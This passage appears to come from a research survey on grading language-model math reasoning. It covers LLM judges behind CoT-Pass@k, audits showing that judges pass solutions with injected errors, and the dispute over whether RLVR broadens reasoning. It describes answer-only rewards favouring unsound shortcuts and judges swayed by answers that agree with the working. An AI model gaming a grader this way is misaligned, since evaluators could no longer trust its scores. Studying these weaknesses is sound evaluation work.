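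They also compared a judge that had the reference steps with one that had only the problem and the correct final answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human marks and 0 is chance, the judge with the steps scored 0.436 and the one without them scored 0.608, even though the human graders gave up to seven of their ten points for covering the reference steps. They attribute the difference to the second judge accepting unfamiliar but valid arguments more readily. The rubrics of Mang and colleagues are meant to accept any valid method. A proof assistant does so automatically, because it does not require a particular route.

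Some wrong answers come from mostly good reasoning. Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong GSM8K answers and found that 46% came from reasoning that was almost right except for a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. These solutions get no credit if graded on the final answer or on whether every step is correct. Averaging over steps gives them most of the marks, but also gives too much credit to arguments that an error invalidates.

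The scoring method can change how far apart models seem to be. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, the lowest-ranked model had about 77% of the leader's score when a trained scorer averaged over steps, but only about half when a different grader was used and points were deducted for length and early errors. Neither gap is the true one, because the right way to score steps depends on the purpose. An average helps a teacher find out which parts of a method a pupil understands, but a mathematician who wants to rely on a theorem needs every step to hold.

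Reading proofs takes time and expertise, while checking answers against a key takes almost none. The *ProcessBench* annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Wu and colleagues reduced the human work by running their verifier several times on each solution and sending people mainly the solutions on which its verdicts differed. They still needed more than 40,000 expert annotations.

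Automatic grading is cheaper, but its cost grows with the number of steps. In *Right Is Not Enough*, checking the dataset with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost \$0.37 when the model judged each solution as a whole and \$0.97 when it judged every step separately. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring ten solutions of 20 steps each would take about 200 calls to a large model, whereas their method uses one call to write the rubric and a small model for the marking. These costs are small for one benchmark run but become large when an evaluator combines step-level scoring with repeated sampling. For example, 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems produce 30,720 solutions, which at 20 steps each means more than 600,000 steps to check.

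## Whether automatic judges detect faulty reasoning

Nobody can read the reasoning in tens of thousands of attempts, so a benchmark that combines repeated sampling with step-level scoring has to rely on a language-model judge. The best-known score of this kind is CoT-Pass@k. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced it for the dispute over reinforcement learning that the next section covers. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but replaces *c*, the number of correct attempts out of *n*, with *d*, the number that are correct and also have the judge's approval:

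$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the opening example, four of ten attempts reached the right remainder, and one of those four contained a sound derivation. With *k* = 5, pass@k is 1 − 6/252, or 0.98. If the judge approves only the sound attempt, CoT-Pass@k is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5. If it approves all four, the two scores are identical. The judge's entire effect is therefore the gap between the scores. When *k* equals *n*, this gap is the share of problems that have at least one correct answer but none that the judge approves.

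### The original judge and its three votes

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a much larger one. They gave it the problem and the solution, but no answer key. They told it to work through the solution step by step and list calculation, logical and conceptual errors, as well as omissions, even if the final answer was correct. It then had to answer yes or no to whether the reasoning was free of errors.

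The judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution, so Wen and colleagues have it judge each solution three times and report results under three voting rules. "Any-correct" accepts a solution if at least one judgment approves it, "majority-correct" if at least two do, and "all-correct" only if all three do. If the judge wrongly approves a flawed solution 30% of the time, and its three judgments are independent, all three will approve it only 2.7% of the time. The any-correct rule reduces wrongful rejections in the same way. But a judge that overlooks an error once may well overlook it again for the same reason, in which case repeating the judgment helps much less.

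To check the judge, Wen and colleagues read its verdicts on some of the hardest problems. One problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B reached the correct answer, 480, by assuming that the rhombus must be a square, and the judge identified that assumption as an error.

Cases like this show that the judge can find a serious flaw behind a correct answer, but not how often it misses one. Wen and colleagues also say that, for every difficult case, at least one of the three voting rules gave the correct classification. This is a weak guarantee because whenever the three judgments disagree, any-correct accepts the solution and all-correct rejects it, so one of them must be right. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is fallible and call for better judges.

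### An audit with deliberately damaged solutions

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, put known errors into solutions to measure how often judges miss them. They took 720 solutions with correct final answers, written by two Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The problems came from AIME 2026 in English, Turkish and Portuguese, the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad, and Portuguese school-leaving exams. A simple program then made four damaged copies of each solution. When it changed a number, it made only a small change, such as adding one or swapping two digits.

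Three judges each assessed all 3,600 versions three times: DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters), and the original 8-billion-parameter judge, which the audit calls R1-distill. They used the instructions by Wen and colleagues, with small additions for the other two languages. The second column of the table shows each kind of damage in an invented solution of 6 × 7 + 30. The other columns give the share of solutions that each judge accepted under the majority rule.

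| Version | Invented example | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6 × 7 = 42; 42 + 30 = 72; answer 72 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number altered mid-chain | 6 × 7 = 43; 42 + 30 = 72; answer 72 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain deleted | 6 × 7 = 42; answer 72 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 6 × 7 = 42; 42 + 30 = 72; answer 73 | 18% | 34% | 71% |
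| Same wrong answer throughout the chain | 6 × 7 = 42; 42 + 30 = 73; answer 73 | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any of the judges. Deleting the last quarter lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, even though this left a visible break just before the answer.

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did reject most solutions with a wrong final answer. A judge could do this by checking the mathematics, or just by seeing that the working ends in 72 but the answer is 73. The last row helps distinguish these explanations. When the wrong number runs through the whole chain, more of the mathematics is wrong, so a judge that checked it should accept fewer of these solutions. Both judges accepted more of them, and the only change in the solutions' favour was that the chain now agreed with the answer. Taşaltı and colleagues therefore conclude that this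 agreement dominates the two judges' verdicts.

R1-distill doesn't fit this explanation. It accepted fewer solutions when the wrong answer appeared throughout, as a judge that checked the mathematics would. But it also accepted 71% of the solutions whose final answer contradicted their own working, so it wasn't checking carefully. The audit doesn't establish what R1-distill's verdicts depend on.

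CoT-Pass@k first checks answers against the answer key and sends only the correct ones to the judge. The one fault that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 caught reliably would therefore never appear in the responses they judge for this score. The second and third rows of the table are closer to what a judge would have to detect, and the judges did badly on both.

Voting didn't solve the problem either. In individual judgments, V4-Flash approved about 93% of solutions with an altered number. If the three judgments of each solution were independent, all three would approve about 81% of these solutions, but all three approved 90%, almost the same as for unedited solutions (89%). Under the all-correct rule, R1-distill accepted 67% of solutions with their last quarter missing but only 36% of complete ones. Taşaltı and colleagues attribute the low figure for complete solutions to judgments that ended without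 a verdict, which count as rejections under this rule.

### How much the small edits prove

The altered numbers may be slips that a sensible marker would ignore. If a pupil writes 6 × 7 = 43 and then correctly carries on with 42, most teachers would call it a copying error. The edited chains are also long, typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on the competition problems, so some of the changed numbers may be in side calculations or abandoned attempts. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed numbers.

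This objection has some merit, because the 92% to 98% acceptance rates don't measure how often these judges would pass a false theorem or a circular proof. Still, the instructions list calculation errors and ask for a solution free of errors in reasoning. The objection also can't explain why V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 preferred a wrong answer that runs through the whole chain. The judges aren't completely insensitive to bad mathematics, though, since the size of the error mattered in that version. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, but 26% when it was more than twice as large.

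Taşaltı and colleagues knew that the unedited solutions had the right final answers, but nobody had verified the reasoning, so some rejections of these solutions may have been justified. This doesn't affect the main findings, which come from comparing versions of the same solution.

### Why the judge changes newer models' scores so little

Taşaltı and colleagues next examined how such a judge affects actual scores. They computed pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 for ten models, using Qwen3.6 as the judge and excluding the Portuguese exams. The four older models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The six newer ones were versions of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 with at most 9 billion parameters. The first row of the table follows from the attempt counts they report.

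| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the right answer | 7% | 38% |
| Right answers that the judge approved | 62% | 95% |
| Gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k at *k* = 1 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Gap at *k* = 64 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |

At *k* = 1, the gap is the share of all attempts that were right but rejected. This is 38% of 7% for the older models and 5% of 38% for the newer ones, so the two gaps are similar. At *k* = 64, a question still counts as solved if the judge approves even one of its correct answers. When the older models solved a question, they usually had at most eight correct answers, and the judge rejected all of them in 80 of 116 such cases. The newer models usually had more than 32, and the judge rejected all of them in only one of 287 such cases.

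The number of correct answers isn't the whole explanation, because when a question had only one or two, the judge approved 23% of them for the older models and 66% for the newer. The newer models may reason better, or they may write chains that agree with their answers, which the results on damaged solutions suggest is enough to pass this judge. The audit can't separate these possibilities, because it compares existing model families instead of changing one thing at a time, as Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show that the gap would be small for the largest current models, since none of the newer models was large.

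The results for the older models are the best evidence in the judge's favour. It rejected 38% of their correct answers, whereas a judge that checked only the final answer would have rejected none. Three other judges, including R1-distill, produced average gaps of 19.9 to 21.5 points on the same solutions. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, because judges with the same bias would also agree. But the agreement and the rhombus example together make it plausible that these judges detect incoherent reasoning but miss an isolated error in a long, fluent chain.

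Even a fairly good judge would have trouble with a large *k*. Suppose a model has *u* correct answers to a problem, all reached by invalid reasoning, and the judge mistakenly approves each one with probability *f*. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the problem gets credit is

$$1-(1-f)^u$$

With *f* = 0.1 and *u* = 20, this is 88%. So, given enough attempts, a rare mistake by the judge can earn credit under CoT-Pass@k, just as a rare lucky guess can under pass@k. The judge-approved score on AIME 2024 in Section 4 came from 1,024 attempts per problem, so it may still be too high.

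### Scores that depend on running out of tokens

Part of the remaining gap for newer models comes from limits on how many tokens judges and solvers can write, rather than from reasoning. A judgment that reaches the limit without a verdict can't count as an approval, so a solution can fail to get a majority of approvals even though no judgment rejected it.

A Gemma 4 judge often ran out of tokens before finishing its judgment. Taşaltı and colleagues gave it and Qwen3.6 the same solutions, which four newer models had written in "thinking" mode, reasoning at length before answering. The average gap at *k* = 64 was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 with Qwen3.6. On competition solutions by the Qwen3.5 models, Gemma 4 ran out of tokens in 33% to 54% of its judgments. Counting its unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93% of its gap, but the share due to the token limit could be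 smaller, since some of those judgments would have ended in rejection. For the older models, the same recount with Qwen3.6 as the judge left at least 15.2 of the 19.7 points, so token limits don't explain most of that gap.

Token limits can affect the solver's score much more than the judge does. With a 16,384-token limit, the two Qwen3.5 models in thinking mode reached the limit on 84% to 90% of their attempts at the English AIME, and an attempt without a final answer counts as wrong. Raising the limit to 65,536 increased their pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%. CoT-Pass@64 equaled pass@64 at both limits, so adding the judge didn't change the scores.

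### Tests with other errors and stronger judges

The audit didn't include the strongest models from any laboratory, but *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) did. It tested nine models as judges, ranging from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on 1,001 solutions, mostly to school and competition problems from GSM8K and MATH. Each solution has the right answer but one of four flaws: the question lacks a fact that the solution uses, or the solution lacks a step, has its steps in random order, or argues in a circle. Each judge marks a solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counts as noticing the flaw.

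Two other studies damaged solutions differently. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from 450 solutions in which people had labelled every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step in the middle so that it looked plausible but contradicted what came before. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then judged either that step, given the earlier ones, or the whole solution. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) deleted a necessary step and asked four small judges, with up to 26 billion parameters, whether the answer followed.

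| Test | Damage | Damaged cases passed | Intact cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taşaltı and colleagues | One number altered in a long chain | 92–98% | 2–10% |
| Madiraju | One necessary step deleted | 78–99% | 0–3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Missing fact or step, shuffled steps, or circular argument | 17–75% | 3–10% |
| Mittal and Arike, whole solution | One step rewritten | 6–12% | 40–55% |
| Mittal and Arike, single step | One step rewritten | 5–17% | 10–30% |

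The last column matters as much as the one before it. On whole solutions, the judges that Mittal and Arike tested missed few errors but also reported errors in about half of the solutions that had none. GPT-4.1, for instance, would seem an excellent judge if we looked only at the 89% of damaged solutions in which it reported an error, but it also reported one in 55% of the intact solutions.

Judges also reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the whole-solution test, they said that a damaged solution contained an error 88% to 94% of the time, but they identified the damaged step only 56% to 68% of the time. When they chose the wrong step, they tended to choose one that was too early. A score based only on the verdict would count these cases as successes.

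How well a judge detects faulty reasoning seems to depend heavily on what it is asked. When o4-mini had to decide only whether one step followed from the previous ones, it caught 93% of the steps in which only numbers had changed. The audit's judges missed a similar kind of change in a chain of thousands of tokens. The models were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a judge will do better if it checks each step in turn. Checking every step takes more compute, though, and gives the judge more chances to reject a sound solution. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps, as o4-mini did, and its mistakes are independent, it will approve every step of a sound 13-step solution only about a quarter of the time.

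### The strongest judges

Newer models did better in the test by Sun and colleagues. OpenAI's o1 gave less than full marks to 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 to 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine judges, to 83.4%. Even the best judge therefore gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six. All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves, so difficulty with the mathematics can't explain most of the failures. They noticed at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions when the final answer was also wrong.

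Sun and colleagues also tested 195 volunteers on a subset based on the easier GSM8K problems. The volunteers noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions and solved 80.8% of the original problems. The best models judged solutions better than the volunteers did, but the volunteers were not expert markers and had a different set of problems.

Some of these flaws may not be invalid reasoning. One shuffled solution calculates how long someone watched a television show each day but lists the calculations out of order. Every line is correct, and GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but gave the solution full marks. The judge's instructions included a shuffled solution as an example that deserves only 1 point, so GPT-5.4 was wrong under the study's rules. A benchmark meant to test whether the model could do the calculation might reasonably accept the solution.

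One of the circular arguments is also a borderline case. In this problem, a collector has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites invented principles, but it also says that 20 is the number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra treated this as a correct equation and gave full marks. The solution never derives 20, but 20 + 40 = 60 does confirm that 20 is correct. The models' real error rate on clearly invalid reasoning may therefore be lower than the headline figures.

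Missing steps were the hardest flaw for the models to detect, and people did little better than chance on them. Judges in the other studies were also lenient about missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps from their solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, while a version of GPT-4.1 that was shown what was missing gave an average of 2.2. In Madiraju's test, the largest judge passed 95% of the solutions with a deleted step.

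Madiraju cautions that the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, and that a reader can often work out a missing step from the rest. Passing a solution with a missing step may therefore be reasonable, particularly if the score is meant as evidence of ability, because the model may have made the inference without writing it down. The smallest Qwen judge also answered "valid" for 148 of 150 items, so its 99% pass rate mostly shows that it approved almost everything. The largest judge was more selective, rejecting 29% of the solutions that contained an invented fact.

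### The pull of a correct answer

Sun and colleagues read the judges' written reasoning to look for the cause of these failures. Judges often solved the problem themselves, found that their answer matched the solution's, and then overlooked the flaw or made up a justification for it. In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 as the distance between the stops without mentioning the 15. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the student must have used the 15 "internally" and treated the omission as minor.

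In a further experiment, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of them. Replacing only the model's internal representation of the answer with one from the altered version also changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts.

These experiments show that the answer strongly influences the verdict. They don't by themselves show that a correct answer makes the judge overlook bad reasoning, because a judge should reject a wrong answer, and one that had simply missed the flaw would also change its verdict. The models' explanations are better evidence. After the change to the internal representation, the models identified the flaw more often and excused it less often. However, another language model classified these explanations, and it agreed with human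 readers only 75% of the time.

Training a model specifically to score steps doesn't remove the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model (see Section 4), caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with right answers. It caught 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suggest that automatically generated step labels may be partly responsible, because the models that produce them can often fill in a missing step.

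### Replacing the judge with a formal checker

A formal checker avoids this bias because it tests only whether a step follows from its premises. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of logic puzzles with up to 19 valid proofs each. A language model translates every step of a solution into formal logic, and Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, checks whether the cited premises imply that step. Human experts agreed with this method on 98% to 99% of steps and with language-model judges on 77% to 87%, even though only the judges had reference solutions.

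These figures measure overall agreement, so they don't show how many invalid steps the judges passed and how many valid ones they rejected. The puzzles are also unusually easy to formalise, since their creators generated them from seven basic forms of argument, such as inferring *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*". Formalising an olympiad proof is much harder. A mistake in formalising a solution can also make the checker approve or reject a claim that isn't in the solution.

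### Two checks for any score that relies on a judge

Taşaltı and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes such a score should first publish how the judge responds to solutions with injected errors. These solutions should keep their correct final answers, so that the judge can detect the errors only from the reasoning. If the judge approves them as often as the originals, its approval provides no evidence that it can tell sound reasoning from unsound. Each judge needs only one test, on several hundred solutions. In the audit, the test took about a sixth of the tokens that Qwen3.6 used to judge the ten models.

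A little algebra shows why this check is essential. Let *s* be the true share of correct answers that have sound reasoning. Suppose the judge approves sound solutions at rate *t* and unsound ones at rate *f*. The share *a* of correct answers that it approves is then *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*, which gives

$$s = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

When judging whole solutions, o4-mini approved about 60% of the intact ones and 6% of the damaged ones. If it approved 40% of a new model's correct answers, the share with sound reasoning would be about 63% by the formula, so the raw 40% would be much too low. When the damage is an altered number, Qwen3.6's *t* and *f* are both 98%, so the denominator is zero and no correction can recover *s*.

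The correction works only if the injected errors resemble the ones that models make. Small changes to numbers are easy to produce, but the unsound successes in Section 1 came from skipped preconditions, rules generalised from a few cases, and jumps to the right result. A judge could catch every altered number and still miss all of these faults. A more demanding check would therefore include solutions in which human experts had found them.

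The second check is to report the judged score, CoT-Pass@k, beside the plain pass@k for every model and benchmark. Evaluators should do this with more than one token limit for the judge, and both with and without thinking mode. Readers can then see how much the judge changed the score, and whether the difference remains when the judge has enough tokens to finish.

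## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability? How the measure decides the answer

Wen and colleagues devised CoT-Pass@k for a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train many reasoning models. RLVR usually raises single-attempt scores a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new reasoning or only makes the model use its existing reasoning more often. Two groups compared the same pair of models on the same exam and reached opposite conclusions because one group counted all correct answers and the other counted only those with approved reasoning.

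In RLVR, the model makes several attempts at a training problem, a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a right answer reached through a false theorem gets the same reward as one reached through a proof.

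### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models trained for programming and for problems that include images. Each model made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem.

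The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model DAPO-32B started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve, and that the trained model's reasoning stays within the limits of its base model.

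They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves. They tested it at three points on 821 olympiad-level problems kept out of training and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Training steps | Olympiad-level, pass@1 | Olympiad-level, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
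| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the model had more than doubled its pass@1 on the olympiad-level problems but lost 0.8 points of pass@256, or about seven of the 821 problems. On MATH500, it beat the base model on both measures. The researchers repeated the experiment with five other training algorithms. Three of the resulting models finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the olympiad-level problems, and all five did on MATH500. A clear loss appeared only with longer training, reaching about 43 olympiad-level problems by step 450. These runs support the claim that RLVR can reduce coverage, particularly if it continues for long, but doesn't always do so, which is narrower than the paper's headline claim.

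Average scores don't show whether the two models solve the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own typical responses. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning selects among reasoning patterns the base model already has, but the test covered only two AIME problems, too few to show that every line of reasoning was already in the base model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every *k*, so pass@k can detect a gain in coverage when training produces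 one.

### Was the base model guessing?

Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per question for AIME. With that many attempts, random guessing would find about 19 of the 30 answers (see Section 2), as many as the trained model found and only four fewer than the base model. From the counts alone, we can't rule out luck as an explanation for the base model's lead.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They took problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and read the reasoning behind those successes to look for at least one valid chain.

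| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(The base model solved a seventh AIME problem, but its chain skipped steps and the researchers left it out as ambiguous.)

These checks refute the claim that a base model's rare successes are all luck, but they can't show which model reasons better. For the GSM8K problems, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 80% to nearly 100% for the base model and from 74% to 99% for the trained one. The AIME intervals, 36% to nearly 100% for the base model and 22% to 96% for the trained one, are too wide to give a useful estimate of how common valid chains are. The checks also count problems with at least one valid chain, so a model could pass with one valid chain and nineteen invalid ones.

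The AIME check also left out the problems where guessing was most likely. The researchers first had the base model answer without reasoning and removed every question it occasionally got right, leaving 18 of the 30. The curves still crossed on those 18, which is evidence that guessing doesn't explain the whole effect. But the hand check can't show how often the models guessed on the other 12.

The verdict also depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One problem describes a town of 900 people who all own candy hearts, while 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a spade. Exactly 437 people own two of the four things and 234 own three, and the problem asks how many own all four. The model's final equation has the right form, but the model adds the four ownership figures to 1,924 instead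 of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it gets the correct answer, 73. A lenient marker would accept the method, while a strict one would call the solution an unsound success.

The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing is much harder. This is probably the best evidence that the base models' extra coverage is partly real.

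### Counting only approved reasoning

Wen and colleagues returned to DAPO-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and saw the same crossing with pass@k. With CoT-Pass@k, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised its answers. They conclude that the base model's apparent advantage came from flawed solutions that happened to end in the right number.

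The result was less clear on other benchmarks. On MATH500 and AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, the base model found approved solutions within a few attempts, so training had little to add. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which consisted only of math problems with whole-number answers.

The AIME result also depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge that missed most small errors in the audit described in Section 5. It's unclear which model this helps. The real gap is wider than reported if the judge passes many of the base model's flawed chains, but narrower if it favours chains that merely look orderly and training produces more of those. The trained model kept its lead even when all three of the judge's votes had to approve, but they may share the same bias. The finding also comes from only one pair of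 models.

In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that the model's answers improved faster than its reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in the reasoning behind a substantial share of those correct answers. The share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose throughout training.

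### Why rewarding answers might improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain how a reward for answers can improve the steps. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Suppose a sound chain leads to the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with probability β. The average reward is then

$$\mu = p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$$

In a large group of attempts with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

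$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound chains and negative for unsound ones, so training favours sound reasoning on average. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and *p<sub>c</sub>* = 0.3, the average advantages are about +1.00 and −0.43 respectively.

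The key assumption, that sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, is usually reasonable. It fails when an unsound shortcut always gives the right answer to a problem. The false theorem in the opening example gives the right remainder for 7<sup>100</sup> every time, whereas a slip can lead a valid method to the wrong one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning in such cases.

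The assumption can also hold at the start and break down later, because β is an average over every kind of unsound attempt. Suppose a model approaches a problem in three ways:

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of the right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | 10% | 90% | +1.34 |
| Reliable shortcut | 20% | 100% | +1.56 |
| Muddled working | 70% | 0% | −0.64 |

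Here β is only 0.22, because most unsound attempts are muddled, so the assumption holds comfortably. But the shortcut has a larger advantage than the valid derivation. Training will reduce the muddled attempts, and as they disappear, β will approach 1. Once β exceeds α, training will push the model away from the valid derivation and towards the shortcut. The theorem is correct for a given set of probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the share of sound reasoning will keep rising or, as Wen and colleagues say, that any improvement will carry over to new problems.

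### Counting only repeated success

*Beyond Pass@k* examines the dispute in terms of consistency. It describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of problem from OMEGA, a benchmark of program-generated problems, and testing it on different versions of those problems.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| After GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
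| After KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |

KL-Cov is a variant that penalises some changes from the base model, so that training doesn't settle too early on a few kinds of response. GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least one time in five by about half, and the share solved at least four times in five elevenfold. The base model could solve hardly any problems dependably.

On the altered probability problems, the base model still covered more problems than the trained models when a success rate below 1% was enough, but its coverage fell sharply by a threshold of 2.5%. The test set for the standard version of this task has only 30 different answers, so a random guess among them would be right 3.3% of the time. If the altered version has similarly few, a lead at success rates below 1% is not evidence of reasoning.

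These curves are consistent with the crossing that Yue and colleagues found, because pass@k at large *k* mostly reflects the lowest thresholds, where the base model leads. The disagreement is over which part of the curve to call "reasoning ability", and neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound.

### Problems that training fixes

RLVR may improve scores partly by making a model more likely to reach solutions it could already find. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, when it took the most likely token at each step. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before RLVR solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Most people would say it could already solve these problems, although on a test with one attempt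 per problem they would have counted as gains from training.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. Du and colleagues graded another small model's answers with a strict checker, which required a particular format, and a lenient one, which ignored the format. A short RLVR run raised the strict score far more than the lenient one. When the researchers instead strengthened a few internal features in the untrained model, mostly connected with layout and arithmetic signs, its strict score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached through training, while its lenient score changed only modestly. But when they trained for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did produce more correct answers.

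Formatting may also contribute to the crossing curves. If a base model can solve a problem but usually presents the answer in a form the checker rejects, it will score badly with one attempt and well with a hundred. Training that fixes only the format will then look like a gain in reasoning at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 100.

### Problems the base model failed

A more demanding test uses problems that the base model has failed many times. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *MATH-Beyond*, because base models already solved nearly all of AIME 2024 and MATH500 within 1,024 attempts, which left a trained model almost no room to do better. They started with 53,682 competition problems, kept those with whole-number answers that a reasoning model failed to solve in 16 attempts, and dropped any whose official answer neither o4-mini nor GPT-5 mini reproduced. They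 then gave 21 open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and on 41 of these, all 11 models in the "base" group did.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues define expansion as the share of problems that the trained model solves and its base model doesn't, and shrinkage as the reverse. The difference between two pass@k scores hides both, because gains and losses cancel. On problems that the base model failed, only expansion is possible. Several well-known models trained by RLVR, including DeepScaleR-1.5B and a small Nemotron model, showed little expansion.

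This design makes expansion look larger than it is. If the base model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Given another 1,024 attempts with no further training, it would have a 64% chance of solving the problem, and its abilities would appear to have expanded. A fair comparison would give the base model a fresh set of attempts too. Because the bias favours the trained models, their poor results are evidence that the training recipes did little to widen coverage, but they don't show what other recipes or larger models can do.

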